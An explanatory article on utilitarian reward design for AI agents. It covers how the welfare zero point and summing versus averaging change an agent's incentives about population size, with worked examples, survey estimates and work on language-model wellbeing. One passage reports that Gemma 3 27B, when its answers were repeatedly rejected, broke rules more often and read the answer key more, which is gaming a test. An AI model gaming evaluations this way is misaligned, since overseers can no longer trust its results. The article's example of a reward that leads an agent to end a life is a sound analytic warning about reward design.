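# The welfare zero point and population-size incentives in utilitarian rewards for AI agents

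## Utilitarian rewards and the moment population size starts to matter

A utilitarian reward is a number that scores an artificial agent's behaviour by the welfare of the individuals its actions affect. Welfare, written w, is how well or badly a life goes for the individual who lives it. Such rewards are based on utilitarianism, the family of moral theories on which the best action is the one that produces the most welfare, with everyone's welfare counting equally. For many decisions, a designer can write such a reward without much philosophical trouble, because the same action scores highest whether the reward adds up everyone's welfare or averages it. But once the agent's actions can change how many individuals live, or for how long, its choice depends on which level of welfare the designer sets as zero and on whether the designer adds or averages.

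### Agent, policy, reward and return

In reinforcement learning, a piece of software called an agent observes its environment and picks an action. The environment changes in response, and the agent receives a number called the reward. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose actions based on what it observes. Training adjusts the policy so that the agent collects more reward in the long run.

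"In the long run" has a precise meaning. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, a book-length survey of the field, defines the return as the sum of all rewards from now on, each multiplied by a power of a discount factor γ (gamma) between 0 and 1:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

With a discount factor γ of 0.99, a reward of 1 that arrives after 15 steps counts as 0.86 now, and one that arrives after 17 steps counts as 0.84. With γ = 0, only the immediate reward counts. Murphy also interprets γ as the probability that the interaction continues, so γ = 0.99 amounts to assuming a 1 per cent chance at each step that it will end.

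The return is a sum of rewards over time, so anything that lasts longer adds more terms to it. When an episode ends, the agent enters a terminal state, where the reward is 0 forever. This convention is harmless in a game of chess. A reward that stops counting a person at death applies the same convention to a single life, where it has consequences because each further day of living raises the return only if that day's reward is above 0.

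### What makes a reward utilitarian

The word "utilitarian" is more useful as a description of what an agent's reward measures than of how the agent maximises it. A utilitarian reward measures how well individuals' lives go and gives each individual the same weight. Roff (2020), in *Expected Utilitarianism*, argues more broadly that a reinforcement learner is "akin to a hedonistic act utilitarian", with reward in the place of pleasure. Both choose the act with the best expected total, but a reinforcement learner's reward need not include anyone's welfare. A chess program with a reward of +1 for a win, for example, maximises as hard as any other agent. Roff also notes that utilitarianism is not a doctrine of egoism, and that the values an agent ends up serving depend on how its designer specifies the reward.

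In *Welfare as a Guiding Principle for Machine Learning*, Rosenfeld and Xu (2025) use the standard economic definition of social welfare, which is the average over a population of each person's utility (a number for how well off they are) times a weight that a planner chooses. Setting every weight to 1 gives utilitarian welfare. They stress that equal weights are also a value judgement, one that machine learning engineers make without noticing whenever they maximise average accuracy. Their formula takes the population as given, so the policy affects what its members get but not who they are.

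The usual argument for adding up utilities rests on the same assumption. *The Sign Estimator* (2025) cites a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955. Suppose that the preferences of each individual and of society over gambles obey the axioms of expected utility theory. Suppose also that society treats individuals symmetrically and is indifferent between two gambles whenever all the individuals are. Then social welfare must be the sum of individual utilities, up to a positive multiplier and an added constant. *The Sign Estimator* applies this result to reinforcement learning from human feedback, the common method for training chatbots on people's judgements of their answers, and interprets this training as an attempt to maximise the sum of users' utilities. In the theorem, the added constant doesn't change how society ranks the gambles, because the same individuals appear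 in every one.

A designer can also reward utilitarian judgement directly, without assigning welfare numbers. *MoralReason* (2025) trains language-model agents on moral dilemmas by rewarding reasoning that follows a chosen ethical framework, and reports a clear shift towards utilitarian choices on dilemmas unlike those in training. The reward doesn't add up anyone's welfare, so any view about population size that the agent ends up with comes from the training material.

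### Fixed and variable populations

A population is fixed when the same individuals live, for the same length of time, whatever the agent does. *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier* (2025) contains a tidy invented case: after a natural disaster an aid agency divides its resources among 12 clusters of people, who differ in income, in population density and in how near they live to critical infrastructure. The 12 clusters are given at the start. (In a real disaster the aid might well decide who survives, so the fixed population is a simplification.)

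In a fixed population like this one, the sum and the average of welfare rank options the same way, because the average is the sum divided by a constant. *Pessimistic Evaluation* (2024), a paper on comparing search and recommendation systems, omits the divisor for this reason. The zero point doesn't affect the ranking either, since subtracting 3 from everyone's welfare lowers every option's score by the same amount.

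A population is variable when the agent's actions affect who lives, how many live or how long they live. Philosophers have worked on such cases for decades under the name of population ethics. Greaves, in *Population axiology*, a survey of the theories, gives some everyday examples:

- whether to have another child;
- how to divide life-saving resources between the young, who might go on to have children, and people past reproductive age;
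- how much to spend on preventing climate change that would reduce the number of people the Earth can sustain;
- whether to fund condom distribution in poorer countries.

She argues that a settled view on fixed populations leaves these questions open. A utilitarian about fixed populations can still rank populations of different sizes by total welfare, average welfare or some compromise, because all of these give the same ranking when population sizes are equal. Ranking by total welfare also requires a zero point on the welfare scale, which ranking by average welfare does not.

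Greaves counts everyone who is ever born, so on her definition a killing leaves the population the same size and makes one lifetime worse. But if a designer computes the reward at each time step from whoever is alive at that step, a death removes a term from the sum and a person from the average, much as a prevented birth does. For an agent with that kind of reward, decisions about how long people live are therefore decisions about population size, as decisions about births are.

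### Systems that affect who lives

Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, drew up a list of AI systems for which it is a practical question "who should exist or keep existing". It has four entries: autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons; risk scores in criminal justice, because prison shortens lives; decision support in high-stakes bureaucracies, for instance a system that allocates doctors' time, laboratory tests and money, with effects on lifespan, quality of life and fertility; and open-ended autonomous AI that takes important actions without its designers' input. The list dates from 2019, when the last entry was mostly a forecast. Eckersley set these systems against the self-driving car that must choose whom to hit, a case which he thought had taken up far too much attention. A car will almost never foresee such a choice and be unable to avoid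 it, whereas the systems on his list make decisions about lives as their ordinary work. (His own conclusion was that they should not rank all outcomes on a single scale.)

Eckersley argues that the same conflicts already exist in the formulas human bureaucracies use, so the theory shouldn't wait just because present AI systems make only small changes to the world, though that does lower the stakes. Britain's National Health Service, for example, uses the quality-adjusted life-year, which values each expected year of life according to its quality. If an agent's reward consisted of such years, it would also be a sum over life-years and would have a zero point.

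Researchers have trained agents for some of this work, so far in simulation. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Efficient and Fair Allocation of Healthcare Resources*, Li, Mao and colleagues (2023) trained an agent to allocate ventilators in an intensive care unit simulated from real patient records. The agent receives +1 for each patient who leaves alive after ventilation, −1 for each who dies, whether on a ventilator or for lack of one, and 0 for an empty bed. The reward also includes a small penalty for each ventilator in use and a penalty for racial imbalance in who gets one. Li and colleagues describe this reward as a combination of utilitarian and egalitarian objectives. In their tests, the agent's policy led to fewer excess deaths than the rules various governments use, which are based on severity of illness or on existing conditions.

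Where the zero sits in this agent's reward hardly affects its choices, even though the agent decides who goes on living. Patients arrive at random, outside the agent's control, and each gets exactly one score at the end. If the designer added 5 to the score for both outcomes, every policy would gain the same amount, leaving discounting aside. If the designer instead rewarded the agent for each day of each patient's life, according to how good the day was, the number of terms in the sum would depend on the agent's decisions, even with the same ward and patients. A patient kept alive on a ventilator for three bad weeks would add 21 terms, and whether they were positive or negative would depend on where the designer had placed the zero.

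Wildlife managers change population sizes on purpose. Yin, Marrero and colleagues (2026), in *Spread of Chronic Wasting Disease under Stochastic Environmental Conditions*, trained an agent to fight a fatal brain disease in a simulated population modelled on Texas white-tailed deer. In the simulation without random noise, an agent that could only adjust the hunting rate suppressed the disease but cut the population by about 58 per cent. An agent that could also decontaminate the environment more than doubled the population and brought infection close to zero. The strategy also depends on the weights in the reward, which represent the decision-maker's priorities. Yin and colleagues capped the hunting rate at the level beyond which their model predicts extinction, so they ruled out hunting the population to extinction by hand instead of leaving that to the reward.

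Their model tracks healthy deer, infected deer and the infectious material in the soil, but not how well a deer's life goes. If it included a measure of welfare, the value of doubling the herd would depend on whether an ordinary deer's life scored above or below zero. Wildlife agencies are not used to making that judgment. A fishing agent in *Power and accountability in reinforcement learning applications to environmental policy* (2022) also has a reward that leaves out animal welfare. The agent sets a catch quota at each step, and its reward is the harvest. The quota largely determines how many fish live, but the reward is not utilitarian towards fish because it counts them only as catch.

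Advice on fertility or climate policy affects population size more slowly, through other people's choices. A system that scores a family-planning programme or a carbon target by future welfare still has to assign some value to the lives of people who will exist only if a particular policy is chosen. Digital minds would be the extreme case, though whether any program can have welfare is an open question. If some can, an operator could start ten thousand copies with one command and stop them with another, and an agent in charge of the servers would control population size more directly than any ministry.

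### The four-resident example

These cases are too messy for comparing formulas, so here is a small artificial one. Four residents have welfare levels of 8, 8, 6 and 2 on a scale from 0 to 10. An agent takes one action, and its reward depends on the residents who are alive afterwards.

| Option | What the agent does | Welfare levels afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Keep | Leaves things as they are | 8, 8, 6, 2 |
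| Add | Brings a fifth resident into existence at 5 | 8, 8, 6, 2, 5 |
| Improve | Raises the resident at 2 to 4 | 8, 8, 6, 4 |
| End | Ends the life of the resident at 2, painlessly | 8, 8, 6 |

None of the options affects anybody else. Nobody grieves, the newcomer takes nothing from the others, and the agent knows every number exactly. No real decision is like that, but the example is a test of reward formulas, not a proposal. It includes End to check whether a formula ranks End above Keep, which the designer should know before training an agent on it.

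The designer must make two choices before any formula can rank the options. The first is the zero point z, the welfare level that the reward treats as neither good nor bad, so that a resident with welfare w contributes w − z. The second is whether to sum the contributions or average them. Neither choice affects the ranking of Keep and Improve, since four people live either way and one of them is better off under Improve. But both can change whether the agent prefers Keep or Add. If z is 0 and the reward is a sum, the newcomer contributes 5 and the agent picks Add. With the same z, an average falls from 6 to 5.8 when the newcomer is added, so the agent picks Keep. The agent also picks Keep if the reward is a sum and z is 6, because the newcomer then contributes −1, even though their welfare is still 5.

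## What "zero welfare" means and how people have tried to locate it

The value of z can decide whether an agent adds a fifth resident, so a designer might look for an existing estimate of zero welfare rather than pick z arbitrarily. Philosophers, economists and psychologists have all tried to locate zero welfare. But they use "zero" for at least four different levels, and a good estimate of one can be a bad estimate of another.

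### Four levels called zero

The hedonic zero is the level of an experience that is neither pleasant nor unpleasant, such as staring at a wall. It applies to moments and involves no comparison with death, so knowing when you will die would not change how much a stubbed toe hurts.

Even this level may not be a single point. Williams (2026) notes in *Do bots feel bad?* that neuroscientists have not settled whether one mechanism runs from unpleasant through zero to pleasant, or whether pleasure and displeasure each have their own dimension. If there are two dimensions, eating a very hot curry can be both pleasant and unpleasant at once, and someone has to decide how much pleasure offsets how much displeasure before the two can be combined into one number with one zero.

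The neutral level for continuing is the level at which a further stretch of an existing life adds nothing to that life's value. A father who sits up for a week with a sick child may not have one pleasant hour but still be glad to have lived that week. His week is below the hedonic zero and above the neutral level for continuing. A strict hedonist, who thinks that only pleasant and unpleasant experiences matter to how well a life goes, would deny that the two levels can differ. The philosopher John Broome uses the term in *Weighing Lives* (2004) and distinguishes this level from the one that matters for adding new people.

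A neutral lifetime is a whole life that is neither good nor bad for the person who lives it. The critical level is the lifetime welfare at which adding a new life makes the world neither better nor worse. A neutral lifetime concerns one person's interests, while the critical level comes from comparing a world where that person exists with one where they never do. On the total view, the critical level equals the welfare of a neutral lifetime. On a critical-level view it is higher, so a life can be slightly good for the person who lives it and still make the world slightly worse.

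A period of someone's life can have zero welfare even when the life as a whole is far from zero. Suppose a woman of 80 falls into a dreamless sleep for a year and then dies without waking. Nothing in that year is pleasant or unpleasant, and most people would probably say that the year was neither good nor bad for her. Yet her life as a whole may have been excellent, and the world may be much better for her having been born.

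Now suppose she spends the last year awake and in severe pain. That year is below the neutral level for continuing, and her life would have gone better without it, but her lifetime as a whole is still far above neutral. Conversely, a miserable life can end with a good year that is well worth having, even if the life as a whole was bad for the person. So knowing whether part of a life is above or below zero isn't enough to tell whether the whole life is.

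Judging whether a whole life is above or below neutral also requires a theory of what makes a life go badly. The Global Priorities Institute's *Mind and Value Research Agenda*, a list of open problems for philosophers, says that our understanding of this is limited, especially for harms other than pain and felt unpleasantness. One open question it includes is whether these gaps affect how reliably we can tell which individuals have lifetime welfare above or below zero.

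### How a summed reward merges the four

A reward that adds up w − z over time steps has room for only one of these levels. Leaving discounting aside, a person who lives for T steps contributes

(w₁ − z) + (w₂ − z) + … + (w_T − z) = T × (average w − z)

A step at z adds nothing to the return, so z is the hedonic zero if w measures how pleasant each step is. Prolonging a life by one step at z leaves the return unchanged, so z is also the neutral level for continuing a life. A life whose average welfare equals z contributes nothing overall, which makes it a neutral lifetime. Creating a life changes the return by the amount that life contributes, so the critical level is also z.

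Suppose the woman with the painful last year has 80 years at 7 and one at 1, with z at 2. The good years contribute 80 × 5 = 400 and the last one contributes −1, for a total of 399. An agent with this reward counts her birth as a large gain and her last year as a small loss, which matches the intuitive verdict. The match depends on the designer accepting the same level for new lives and further years. A designer who wants new lives to meet a higher standard can't get that by raising z, because a higher z also lowers the value of further years. The reward has to subtract a separate term once per life instead.

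Dreamless sleep raises a different problem. Suppose that w rates momentary experience from 0 to 10, with 5 for "neither pleasant nor unpleasant", and that the designer has taken z = 2 from a survey about when life stops being worth living. An hour of dreamless sleep is rated 5, so it earns a reward of w − z = 3. An agent managing a hospital with this reward would collect 3 units for every hour it kept a permanently unconscious patient alive. Setting z to 5 removes that reward, but then every hour of the father's week with his sick child counts as a loss. No choice of z solves both problems, because the designer has combined a measure of how pleasant a moment is with a zero point for whether life is worth living.

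A more basic question is whether welfare can be added up at all. Nebel (2023), in *The Sum of Well-Being*, approaches it through the theory of measurement. Lengths add up because laying two rods end to end gives a rod as long as both together. Nebel looks for an equally natural way of joining the things that have welfare, and considers joining stretches of time within a life and joining whole lives, led side by side or one after another. The choice determines what zero means, because any scale built this way assigns zero to whatever adds nothing when joined to something else. Zero is the neutral level for continuing a life if the things joined are stretches of time, and the level of a whole life that adds nothing if they are lives.

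The Global Priorities Institute asks in its agenda whether the length of an experience should be measured by the clock or by how long it feels to the subject. Person-steps measure clock time, so a reward that sums over them gives a slow afternoon and a quick one the same weight, even if the slow one contains more experience.

### Sixty units or a hundred and fifty

Charity evaluators ran into the zero point before AI designers did, because they compare charities that save lives with charities that make lives better. The Happier Lives Institute, a research group that does this by measuring wellbeing, published a short review of the evidence in September 2026. Its authors, Dupret and Plant (2026), in *Current estimates of the neutral point and some conceptual notes*, work in units called WELLBYs. One WELLBY is a gain of one point on a 0–10 wellbeing scale for one person for one year. To value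 a life saved, they use

wellbeing gained = Σₜ (Wₜ − N) × (1 − δ)ᵗ + grief avoided

Here Wₜ is the person's wellbeing in year t, N is the neutral point, δ is a yearly discount for uncertainty about the future, and the sum covers the years the person gains. The last term is the grief other people are spared. Apart from that term, the formula is a discounted sum of w − z over person-years, so it has the same structure as the agent's reward.

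In their example, somebody who is rescued goes on to live another 30 years at 7 out of 10. Without discounting or grief, the rescue is worth (7 − 5) × 30 = 60 WELLBYs if the neutral point is 5, and (7 − 2) × 30 = 150 if it is 2. Lowering the neutral point from 5 to 2 therefore makes the same rescue worth two and a half times as much.

The choice of neutral point, N, can reverse a decision. A rival programme that raises three people's wellbeing by one point each for 30 years is worth 90 WELLBYs whatever N is, because N cancels out when the same people live for the same time. The rescue is worth less than that if N is 5 (60 WELLBYs) and more if N is 2 (150 WELLBYs). The two programmes are worth the same when N is 4.

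The Happier Lives Institute's report on an earlier pilot survey explains why most wellbeing research could ignore the problem. Comparing how well people's lives go requires assuming that your 6 out of 10 means the same as mine, and that the step from 4 to 5 is as big as the step from 8 to 9. Trading the quality of lives against their quantity also requires knowing which point on the scale is equivalent to non-existence.

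### What the surveys found

Dupret and Plant list eight estimates of that point, drawn from five surveys. Samuelsson and colleagues ran the institute's pilot in 2023. Peasgood and colleagues produced the figure of 2 that the UK Treasury cites in the Green Book, its manual for judging public spending. IDinsight, a research organisation, interviewed people in Ghana and Kenya in 2019 about their preferences. Moss surveyed people for Rethink Priorities, and Jamison and colleagues ran the largest survey, in three countries. Dupret and Plant converted the answers that were originally on a scale of 0 to 100.

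| Survey | What respondents judged | Sample | Estimate (0–10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDinsight | The point on a ladder at which life is worse than dying | 70, Ghana and Kenya | 0.56 |
| Samuelsson and colleagues | When life is no longer worth living | 79, UK | 1.26 |
| Peasgood and colleagues | Time trade-offs, a method from health economics | 75, UK | 2.00 |
| Jamison and colleagues | Policies that save people from dying | 1,800 in Brazil, China and the UK | 2.39 |
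| Moss | The level at which they would rather be alive than dead | 35, probably UK | 2.49 |
| Jamison and colleagues | Policies that save people from non-existence | 1,800 in Brazil, China and the UK | 2.54 |
| Samuelsson and colleagues | Where satisfaction and dissatisfaction balance | 128, UK | 5.30 |
| Moss | The lowest acceptable level for living an extra year | 101, probably UK | 6.05 |

The mean estimate is 2.82, or 2.58 when weighted by sample size. In the 30-year example, the rescue is worth about 193 WELLBYs under the lowest estimate and 28.5 under the highest, nearly a sevenfold difference.

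The mean of 2.82 doesn't describe the eight estimates well. None of them lies between 2.54 and 5.30. Six average about 1.9 and the other two about 5.7, so the mean depends on how many surveys used each kind of question. One more survey about the balance of satisfaction would raise it without adding evidence about when life is worth continuing. Weighting by sample size doesn't help much, because Jamison and colleagues' two figures then get almost 90 per cent of the weight.

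Most of the underlying work is also hard to check. Dupret and Plant advise against relying on the Peasgood figure because the paper isn't available anywhere, the sample is small, and the method doesn't involve asking about wellbeing directly. The first complaint is fair, but Moss's survey is also unpublished and Jamison and colleagues' has yet to appear, so five of the eight figures come from work that readers can't look up in a journal. Both of those surveys also mix several notions of wellbeing in one scale. Dupret and Plant say the field needs a lot more research, and anyone who uses a neutral point should show how the results change with other values.

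Which of the four residents count as below zero depends on which estimate is used. The resident at 2 is above two of the estimates, level with one and below the other five. The possible newcomer at 5 is above six and below two. Even the resident at 6, who would not seem badly off, is just below the highest estimate.

### Why "worth living" gives lower answers than "satisfied"

Dupret and Plant attribute much of the disagreement to differences in the questions researchers ask. People give higher numbers when asked about neutral wellbeing than when asked about death or whether life is worth living. The pilot survey of British respondents shows this most clearly because both questions used the same 0–10 life satisfaction scale. The point of balance between satisfied and dissatisfied was 5.30, and the point where life stops being worth living was 1.26.

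The four levels help explain the gap. Somebody looking for the point between satisfied and dissatisfied wants the middle of an attitude, much as the hedonic zero is the middle of a feeling, and on a scale from 0 to 10 the natural answer is about 5. Somebody who considers whether life is still worth living compares it with having no more life, and that comparison defines the neutral level for continuing. You can be dissatisfied with how your life has gone and still want more of it because you enjoy your mornings, look forward to your daughter's wedding, or think things may improve.

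Dupret and Plant suggest, for example, that a person who rates their life at 2 out of 10 may expect their days at that level to contain about as much happiness as unhappiness. The two answers would then be compatible, because the neutral point for happiness could be 5 on a happiness scale and correspond to 2 on a life satisfaction scale.

The low answers could also be too low. A question about whether life is "worse than dying" may make respondents think of the process of dying, the people they would leave behind, or a religious duty to go on living. These are good reasons to stay alive, but they don't belong in a measure of how well a person's life goes for them. If the answers reflect the family's grief, a reward that also counts that grief separately, as Dupret and Plant's formula does, would count it twice.

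Moss's survey complicates the explanation. Both of its questions were about living and dying, but people put the level at which they would rather be alive than dead at 2.49 on average, and the lowest acceptable level for an extra year at 6.05. The word "acceptable" probably made people think about what somebody ought to have. But the samples were small and of different sizes, so chance may account for some of the difference.

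Only Jamison and colleagues asked separately about death and non-existence. Their figures, 2.39 for policies that save people from dying and 2.54 for policies that save people from non-existence, are nearly the same. People may really place the neutral level for continuing and the critical level close together. Or respondents may have taken both questions to be about saving someone who already exists, since it is hard to imagine saving someone from never existing.

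### Could theory settle it?

If surveys can't fix the neutral point, it might be possible to fix it by argument, but Dupret and Plant find a problem with each obvious candidate on a 0–10 life satisfaction scale. The rationale for 5 is that somebody who is neither satisfied nor dissatisfied with life presumably has zero wellbeing, if wellbeing consists in life satisfaction. But a substantial number of people around the world rate their lives below 5, and it would follow that extending their lives is bad. Setting the neutral point at 0 avoids this, but since nobody can report a score below 0, no life could be bad for the person living it, not even one of constant agony. A number in between avoids both results but looks ad hoc.

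They think the answer depends on what wellbeing is. If it is happiness, a life is worth continuing when it's happy on average, and the midpoint of a happiness scale is a reasonable zero. A survey of the public then has little authority, because the zero follows from the theory. If wellbeing is a person's own judgement of their life, it may be up to each person to say where their neutral point lies, just as they say what makes their life go well. Surveys make more sense in that case, but they needn't produce one number for everybody.

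The agent's reward would then need a separate z for each resident, who would contribute w minus their own z. Suppose two people both report 3, but one considers life worth living down to 1 and the other only down to 4. The first would contribute 2 and the second −1. If the designer averages their thresholds and uses 2.5 for both, the reward counts the second person's life as worth living, against that person's own judgment. Using the personal thresholds avoids this, but it lets people affect the reward by what they say, and it gives less credit for each further year of life to a person with a demanding standard for a life worth living.

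### Death as zero in health measures

Health economists avoid some of these difficulties by setting the zero of their scale at death by convention. In the quality-adjusted life-year, a year in full health counts as 1 and being dead counts as 0, and researchers use people's choices to place each state of ill health on the scale. In a time trade-off, a researcher asks how many healthy years would be as good as ten years with severe back pain. If someone answers six, their value for severe back pain is 6/10, or 0.6.

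The scale continues below 0. Some people would rather die at once than spend ten years in a particular state. That state then gets a negative value, and each further year in it lowers the total. Zero marks a state no better or worse than being dead, so it is the neutral level for continuing a life. The method doesn't give a neutral level for a whole life or for adding a person, because it starts from somebody who is already alive and choosing.

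Converting health into wellbeing raises the difficulty again. Dupret and Plant point out that the Treasury's guidance converts the value of a quality-adjusted life-year into WELLBYs, using the neutral point as the lower end. Suppose people in full health rate their lives at 8. If being dead corresponds to 2 on the wellbeing scale, a healthy year is worth 6 WELLBYs. If it corresponds to 5, the same year is worth only 3, so for any fixed price on a healthy year, each WELLBY is worth twice as much money.

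### A zero point for language models

Researchers have also claimed to find a zero point in AI systems. A reward that included software's welfare in its sum would need one. *AI Wellbeing* (2026), a Center for AI Safety paper by Ren, Li, Mazeika and colleagues, studies what it calls functional wellbeing in language models, meaning behaviour that resembles signs of good or bad welfare in beings that have welfare. The paper leaves open whether any model is conscious. Its abstract claims that "a zero point separates good from bad experiences".

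Williams describes how they built the scale. They took transcripts of many kinds of conversation, from clerical chores to abuse, and put two at a time into a model's input, laid out as if the model had taken part in both. They then asked the model "Which one of these experiences made you more happy / less sad?" From many such answers they estimated an average value μ for each conversation and a spread σ for how much that value varies. In the standard version of this method, which goes back to the psychologist Louis Thurstone, the probability that a model picks A over B is

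P(A over B) = Φ( (μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, a curve that rises from 0 to 1 and equals one half when the two averages are equal. Only the difference μ_A − μ_B appears in the formula. If you add 10 to every μ, each prediction stays exactly the same. Choices between pairs can therefore show which conversations a model ranks higher, and by how much, but they can't show where good ends and bad begins.

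Ren and colleagues needed a further technique to locate an absolute zero, and what such a zero means depends on the extra evidence used to fix it. In one of their measures, models rated single conversations from 1 to 7, with 4 for "neither happy nor unhappy". A zero that matched the 4 would be a reported version of the hedonic zero. In another, models compared bundles of options. If the value of a bundle is the sum of the values of its parts, then zero is the value of an item that makes a bundle neither better nor worse, much as in Nebel's account of what it takes to add things up. Ren and colleagues also gave models a stop button to end conversations, which they used more in conversations with low scores. A zero at the point where a model is as likely to leave as to stay would be closest to the neutral level for continuing. These three zeros need not coincide. Even the rankings agree only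 in part, since the ratings from 1 to 7 had an average correlation of 0.47 with the pairwise scores across 42 models.

The Center for AI Safety reports average scores by type of conversation. Positive personal reflection scored +2.30, creative and intellectual work +1.32 and coding +0.70. Attempts to make the model break its rules scored lowest, at −1.63. Many types scored close to zero, including legal and compliance tasks (+0.13), nonsensical input (−0.04) and writing bad news (−0.12). Raising the zero point by 0.2 would make legal work a negative experience, while lowering it by 0.2 would make nonsensical input and writing bad news positive ones.

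The Center's AI Wellbeing Index, which ranks commercial models, depends on that line. A model's score is the share of conversations in a fixed set that are not confidently negative for it. The confidence requirement gives some protection, because conversations very near the zero don't count against a model. But a shift in a model's zero still changes its score, even if its preferences stay the same. The Center for AI Safety's *New Research on AI Wellbeing* reports that Grok 4.20 scored highest and Gemini 3.1 Pro lowest among the leading models tested, and that smaller models generally scored higher than larger ones from the same family. Since each model has its own fitted scale, that pattern could mean that larger models dislike more of their work, or that the method places their zero higher.

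Williams, who held a summer fellowship at the Center, accepts that Ren and colleagues found consistent preferences but doubts that they found anything like pleasure and pain. The same data would fit a model that has preferences without pleasant or unpleasant states, a model that judges some conversations to be inappropriate, or a model that plays a character with feelings. The wording of the question makes the last possibility more likely, because it presupposes that the model can be happy or sad. He argues that the stop button is better evidence, but the results varied a lot between models. A model that has learned which topics are off limits might also both end those conversations and report that they made it sad. Ren and colleagues also showed that a simple readout of a model's internal activity predicts its choices almost as well as the fitted scale does (82.9 per cent against 84.6).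 They did not test whether altering that activity would make the model press the button.

Each of these readings gives the zero a different meaning. If the scores reflect preferences, a negative score marks a conversation the model would rather not have, whether or not the conversation feels bad. If they reflect role-play, the zero belongs to the character and might move when the model plays another one. The zero resembles the hedonic zero in people only if the scores track something like pleasantness. It doesn't measure whether a whole existence is good or bad in any of these cases. A support chatbot that spends half its time with abusive users might want to leave those conversations even if its existence isn't bad overall.

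Jhaveri, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Welfare for AI Safety*, are more optimistic about measuring such states. They stress that Ren and colleagues' measures agree more in larger models, and they tie a model's functional welfare to how well it represents itself as doing relative to its goals. In their preliminary experiment on Google's Gemma 3 27B, repeatedly rejecting the model's answers raised several indicators of frustration and made it more likely to break rules. For example, the rate at which it read the answer key rose by 38 percentage points. The experiment measured a change, which would be the same wherever the zero lay. Closer agreement between measures wouldn't locate the zero either, if they agree only on how conversations rank.

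A reward that sums welfare over running copies of a model needs a zero point, z. With ten thousand copies running for a thousand steps, an error of 0.2 in z changes the return by two million units, and the evidence on language models so far can't rule out an error of that size.

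## Why adding a constant to welfare can change who lives

The effect of an error in z grows with the number of running copies because the reward subtracts z for every copy at every step. The same happens with people, since any constant a designer adds to or subtracts from welfare enters the return once per person-step (one individual alive for one time step). If the agent's actions affect the number of person-steps, the constant can change which action the agent takes.

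### The derivation

Suppose the reward at each step is the sum of w − z over everyone alive. The discounted return is

G = Σₜ γᵗ Σᵢ (wᵢₜ − z)

where the inner sum covers each individual i who is alive at step t. Collecting the welfare terms and the z terms separately gives

G = W − zN

W is the discounted sum of everyone's welfare. N is the discounted number of person-steps, so the nₜ people alive at step t add γᵗnₜ to it. If outcomes are uncertain, W and N are expected values and the formula stays the same.

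Now raise z by δ. W and N describe what happens to people, so neither changes, and the return falls by δN. A policy that leads to many person-steps loses more than a policy that leads to few. For two policies A and B,

G_A − G_B = (W_A − W_B) − z(N_A − N_B)

If both lead to the same number of discounted person-steps, z drops out and their order never changes. If A leads to more, the two policies tie at

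z* = (W_A − W_B) / (N_A − N_B)

The agent prefers A when z is below z* and B when z is above it. If A differs from B only in having extra lives, z* is the average welfare of the extra person-steps. Effects on existing people also count in the numerator. For example, if adding a person at welfare 5 for one step lowers somebody else's welfare by 2, z* is 3.

On a welfare scale from 0 to 10, a z above 10 makes every person-step a loss, so the agent gets its best possible return, 0, if nobody is alive. A z below 0 makes every person-step a gain, even a step of agony at w = 0. A designer could put z outside the scale by mistake when changing units. Multiplying both w and z by the same positive number doesn't change which policy is best, but if a programmer converts the welfare data from a 0–10 scale to a 0–1 scale and forgets to convert a z of 5, every life counts as a loss.

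Discounting also makes the timing of lives matter. With γ = 0.99, a ten-step life that starts now counts as 9.56 person-steps, and one that starts ten steps later counts as 8.65. Raising z by 1 therefore reduces the value of the earlier life more, and a high enough z gives the agent a reason to postpone lives as well as to prevent them.

### The four residents at three zero points

In the four-resident example, Keep scores 24 − 4z, Add scores 29 − 5z, Improve scores 26 − 4z and End scores 22 − 3z.

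| Option | Residents afterwards | Score at z = 0 | Score at z = 2 | Score at z = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep | 4 | 24 | 16 | 4 |
| Add | 5 | 29 | 19 | 4 |
| Improve | 4 | 26 | 18 | 6 |
| End | 3 | 22 | 16 | 7 |

End goes from last place to first across the last three columns, even though nobody's welfare differs between them. Improve stays 2 ahead of Keep in every column because both leave four people alive. Keep and End tie at z = 2, where the worst-off resident contributes nothing. If Keep and End were the agent's only options, any z above 2 would lead it to end that resident's life.

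With all four options available, the agent picks Add when z is below 3, Improve when z is between 3 and 4, and End when z is above 4. The newcomer has a welfare level of 5 and so contributes 5 − z, which exceeds the 2 points that Improve gives the worst-off resident only when z is below 3. End scores higher than Improve when z is above 4 because even the improved life then counts as a loss.

Dupret and Plant collected eight survey estimates of the zero point. The agent would add a fifth resident under the six estimates that are below 3, and kill the fourth resident under the two that are above 4. Most people would probably want it to help the resident at 2, but it would not do that under any of the eight.

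### Utility scales have no zero of their own

The theory of utility that economists have used since the 1940s does not supply the missing zero. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed that if a person's preferences over gambles obey a few consistency axioms, we can assign numbers to outcomes so that the person always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility.

To construct such a scale for Anna, pick two outcomes, say losing her home and getting the job she wants, and call them 0 and 1. If she is indifferent between an ordinary year and a gamble with a 60 per cent chance of the job and a 40 per cent chance of losing her home, the ordinary year gets 0.6. But the labels 0 and 1 were arbitrary. With 20 and 120 instead, the ordinary year gets 80, and the new numbers predict all the same choices. In general, if u represents someone's preferences, so does

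u′ = a·u + b

for any positive a and any b. Measurement theorists call this an interval scale. Celsius and Fahrenheit are related in the same way: both show whether one rise in temperature is twice another, but they put zero in different places. Reward models fitted to people's comparisons leave the same constant open.

This freedom does no harm in Harsanyi's theorem, which covers a fixed population. For n people whose utilities all change in this way,

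Σ(a·uᵢ + b) = a·Σuᵢ + nb

and nb is the same for every option if n is. When the options differ in how many people exist, nb differs between them. Setting a = 1 and b = −z gives the −zN term of the derivation. The three score columns are therefore equally good representations of the residents' preferences, and the theorem gives no reason to prefer one of them.

A designer might try to avoid choosing z by requiring a ranking that stays the same however the welfare scale shifts. Nebel, drawing on work by the economists Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson, points out that, given some modest further assumptions, any such ranking must count an extra life as an improvement exactly when its welfare is above the population's average. If everyone's life were horrible, it would then be good to add people whose lives were only slightly less horrible. Nebel finds this unacceptable. A designer who refuses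 to pick a zero is therefore already committed to a controversial view about population.

### What it would mean to add up welfare

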